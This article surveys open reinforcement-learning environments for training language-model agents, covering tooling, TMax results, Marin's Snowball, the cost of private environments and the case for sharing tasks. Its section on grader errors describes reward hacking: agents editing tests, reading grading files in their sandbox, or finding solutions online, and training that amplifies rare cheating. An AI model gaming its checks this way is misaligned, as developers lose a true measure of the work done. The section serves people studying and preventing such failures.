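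NVIDIA, which released the human judgements in HelpSteer, now offers NeMo Gym, open-source software for building environments and connecting them to a training run. Prime Intellect has made its environments work with NeMo Gym. It also promises to release its contributions alongside new Nemotron models, under licences that allow commercial use. A developer can therefore start from an open NVIDIA model and train it further on open tasks.

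OpenEnv, which Hugging Face and Meta started in 2025, addresses the same problem of incompatible formats. In October 2026 it moved to a body within the Linux Foundation, so its future no longer depends on the two companies alone.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader can reward an attempt that didn't solve the task (a false positive) or give no reward to one that did (a false negative).

False positives often come from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the work. On programming tasks, the agent usually works in the same sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) that holds the grading files, so it may edit a test or find the expected output. R2E-Gym's original environments left the tests where an agent could read them, and Multi-SWE's left the grading scripts readable too. Prime Intellect hides such files until the agent has finished, but has still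 seen reward hacking in its own training runs. It plans to move grading to a separate sandbox. Hiding the files doesn't help if the agent can find the solution on the web or in a later version of the project's code, as people told Barber and Denain that models have done.

Training can make rare cheating common. The exact solution to the standard RLHF objective multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so it favours a successful cheat as much as an honest solution. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and cheats successfully in 1%. If training eliminates the failures, about 5% of attempts will be cheats. If the honest rate were only 0.1%, about 91% would be cheats. Loopholes therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, which are the ones developers most want.

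Prime Intellect's checks can't find the most common kind of false negative. Tests from an old pull request may require a particular error message or internal function name that the task's instructions don't mention. A model that fixes the bug in another way fails, while the reference solution always passes because it comes from the same pull request as the tests. Prime Intellect is working on having AI agents judge such cases, but this would put the biases of AI judges back into a reward meant to avoid them.

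### What training on open tasks achieved

The clearest evidence that open tasks work comes from TMax, a project by Ai2 and the University of Washington. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) chose each task's subject, skills, difficulty level and imaginary user at random, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote instructions, files and tests to match. Some tasks include a picture or sound file that the model must inspect with command-line tools, and some are graded against a threshold, such as 95% accuracy.

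The first release, in June 2026, had 14,600 tasks. Prime Intellect started the environment for every task and found that all of them set up correctly. Ivison and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the starting files. Even if half of the weak-test flags were wrong, more than a third of the tasks had a serious fault that starting the environment could not reveal. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the faulty tasks where it could and dropped the others. The revised collection has 13,565 tasks.

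The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model, on these tasks and on 12 other public sets, using the same method each time. These are some of the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Training tasks | Size of set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 5,500 | 15.9% |
| CLI-Gym | 1,500 | 24.6% |
| SWE-smith | 59,000 | 27.3% |
| Endless Terminals | 2,400 | 28.4% |
| TMax | 13,565 | 29.6% |

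Eleven of the 12 other sets also raised the score, so the benefit isn't limited to one collection. TMax produced the highest score, but its lead over the next-best sets is smaller than the margin of error. On an older version of the test, the best 9-billion-parameter model scored 33%, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model.

The number of tasks made surprisingly little difference in this comparison. The 2,400 tasks from Endless Terminals did about as well as SWE-smith's 59,000, although *Endless Terminals* (2026) attributes its gains to having more environments rather than a cleverer algorithm. One reason is that each run lasted 500 steps with eight tasks per step, so it could use at most 4,000 tasks. Longer runs might favour the bigger sets. The small set also wasted computation because many of its tasks were too easy. Gemini 3 Flash could already solve 92% of them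 on its first attempt, and as the model in training improved, it solved more and more of them on every attempt. The system had to discard those results, and at times generated seven times as many attempts as it could use.

*T1* (2026) converted 14,601 TMax tasks for its experiments, but their graders reported only whether an attempt passed or failed. It therefore assembled another 15,000 tasks with graders that report the result of each test, so that a model can earn partial credit.

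Open tasks can also replace an expensive outside service. A model learning to do web research may run about 10 million searches in training, normally through a company that charges for each one. Ai2 instead saved web pages in advance and had its model search those, as described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026). This cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average wait during an attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The 4-billion-parameter model outperformed the strongest earlier open research agent by an average of 9.7 points on ten benchmarks, and did as well on the live web as on the saved pages. Ai2 released the environments along with the model.

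TMax and similar results show that open tasks can improve a model that has already been through a company's post-training. They can't show how good a model would be if all its post-training data were open, because Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model on unpublished data.

### How much of Snowball's gap is due to data?

Marin, an open project run by Open Athena and researchers at Stanford University, has tried to carry out the whole training process in public. Its Snowball model, released in October 2026, has 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active at a time. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball performs about as well as GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Marin trained Snowball using supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards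 and a form of preference optimization, and also averaged the weights of several models.

Feuer names the lack of high-quality public data for reinforcement learning as one obstacle. He writes that other new AI companies got around it by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams. The engineering matters too, because open-source training software is less mature than what the leading companies use, and the Marin team had to build much of its own. Snowball was also the first Marin model to get serious post-training, so some of the gap may come from inexperience.

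Differences in computing may also have caused the gap. When Marin adjusted its comparison for the computing that went into each model, Snowball had the best average rank, though not by a statistically significant margin. If the adjustment is right, differences in data would account for little of the gap. But Feuer warns that the adjustment method is immature, and the two causes are hard to separate anyway, since a team with few good tasks can't make good use of more computing.

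A fully open project is nine to fifteen months behind, but the share of that lag due to missing data is unknown. Training Snowball's base model on private tasks and on open ones, with the same software and computing power, would settle the question, but no one has yet run that experiment.

### What private environments cost

Barber and Denain give the most detailed prices, from early 2026. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple website costs about $20,000 to copy, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. These prices come from a small group of insiders, some of whom sell environments, but several independently gave the same range for tasks.

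A task therefore costs roughly 30 to 300 times as much as one of Llama 2's human comparisons. At these prices, a private set the size of TMax would cost between $2.7 million and $27 million. TMax is worth at most that much, because buyers pay for expert work and careful checks, and they might have rejected many of its tasks before the repairs.

Why would anyone pay $2,000 for a task when a language model can write one for almost nothing? Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, answer that using a task costs more than buying it. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

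$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

If a company uses the task in five training runs, the computing comes to $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on a worse task makes little sense. Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also used the retail price of a large model, and a company's own costs may be much lower. The costs are also different for a small model. Ivison and colleagues put the cost of renting sandboxes for a full TMax training run at about $3,150, or less than a dollar for each of the 4,000 tasks, not including the graphics processors.

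Exclusive rights make a task four to five times as expensive. Vendors can presumably charge this much because they would otherwise sell the same task to several customers. Private customers therefore already share the cost of some tasks, but only among companies that can afford them.

### For and against a shared stock

The economic argument for sharing is that a task costs the same to make whether one team uses it or a thousand do. Ten groups that each buy similar bug-fixing tasks pay ten times for much the same work. Open collections also let users share the work of checking tasks. Prime Intellect's list of broken tasks saves everyone else from finding them, while a private buyer has to rely on the vendor and its own staff to do so.

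Researchers also need common tasks to compare methods. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, draws on the statistician David Donoho, who attributes much of AI's progress to shared tasks, code and benchmarks. One of Recht's examples is protein structure prediction, where this sharing led to a Nobel Prize. TMax could compare 13 datasets only because all of them were public, and it was the first openly reported use of several of them in reinforcement learning. Lambert, who worked on TMax, still lists open-source environments among the most neglected research questions in post-training.

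Universities have the most to gain from open collections, since few could afford a contract for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) warns that open models in general will fall further behind if good environments stay expensive and closed.

A company can download every open task, add its own private ones and publish nothing. The open tasks remain available and the public still benefits from them, but they alone can't close the gap with the leading companies, which have everything the open developers have and more. Environment makers also have less incentive to contribute, because one that gives away its best work loses the premium for exclusivity and possibly the sale.

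Companies and investors are putting money into the private market. SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments for agents, in July 2026. The same week, Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026) reported that people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had invested in Bespoke Labs, another maker of environments. Bespoke Labs also helped create OpenThoughts-TBLite, a free set of 100 test tasks that Ivison and colleagues used to choose between versions of their models. A company can evidently sell environments and also help release free tasks, but a large free training set may not be as good an advertisement as a small free benchmark.

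Companies that give away large task collections usually sell something that people need in order to use them. Prime Intellect rents out computing and sandboxes, and NVIDIA sells chips. This commercial interest is a better reason to expect continued support than generosity, and open licences let people take the tasks elsewhere. But it affects what gets made. Prime Intellect stores about 135,000 ready-made task environments next to its own sandboxes, so its collection is easiest to use on its own service. A company that rents out computing also has little reason to favour tasks that need less of it.

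Public training tasks can also overlap with the tests used to evaluate models. A developer who trains on all 365,000 tasks in Prime Intellect's collection would also train on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the model's scores on those benchmarks would mean little. Leaving out the benchmarks is easy, but near-copies are harder to spot. Ivison and colleagues searched TMax for any run of 13 words that also appears in the Terminal-Bench tasks and found none. This search would catch copied text, but not the same problem in different words. Reference solutions posted online can also end up in the web text used to train future models. Private tasks are safer in this respect, but outsiders can't check whether a company's private tasks resemble the tests it reports.

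The most serious limit on open tasks may be the computing needed to use them. Lambert shows data from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, where a typical attempt at following a simple instruction took 2 minutes and a typical software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A model has to make many attempts at each task. As tasks get longer, their price becomes a smaller part of the total cost, so making them free helps less.

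For now, a well-funded university group can afford to run useful experiments. Training the 9-billion-parameter TMax model took one to two days on eight machines with Nvidia H100 processors. If each machine had the usual eight processors, that is about 1,500 to 3,100 processor-hours. A group that can afford this would struggle to buy even a tenth of TMax's tasks at private prices, so it could not do this kind of research on small models without the free data. For a model as large as those of the leading companies, free data would save only a minor expense.
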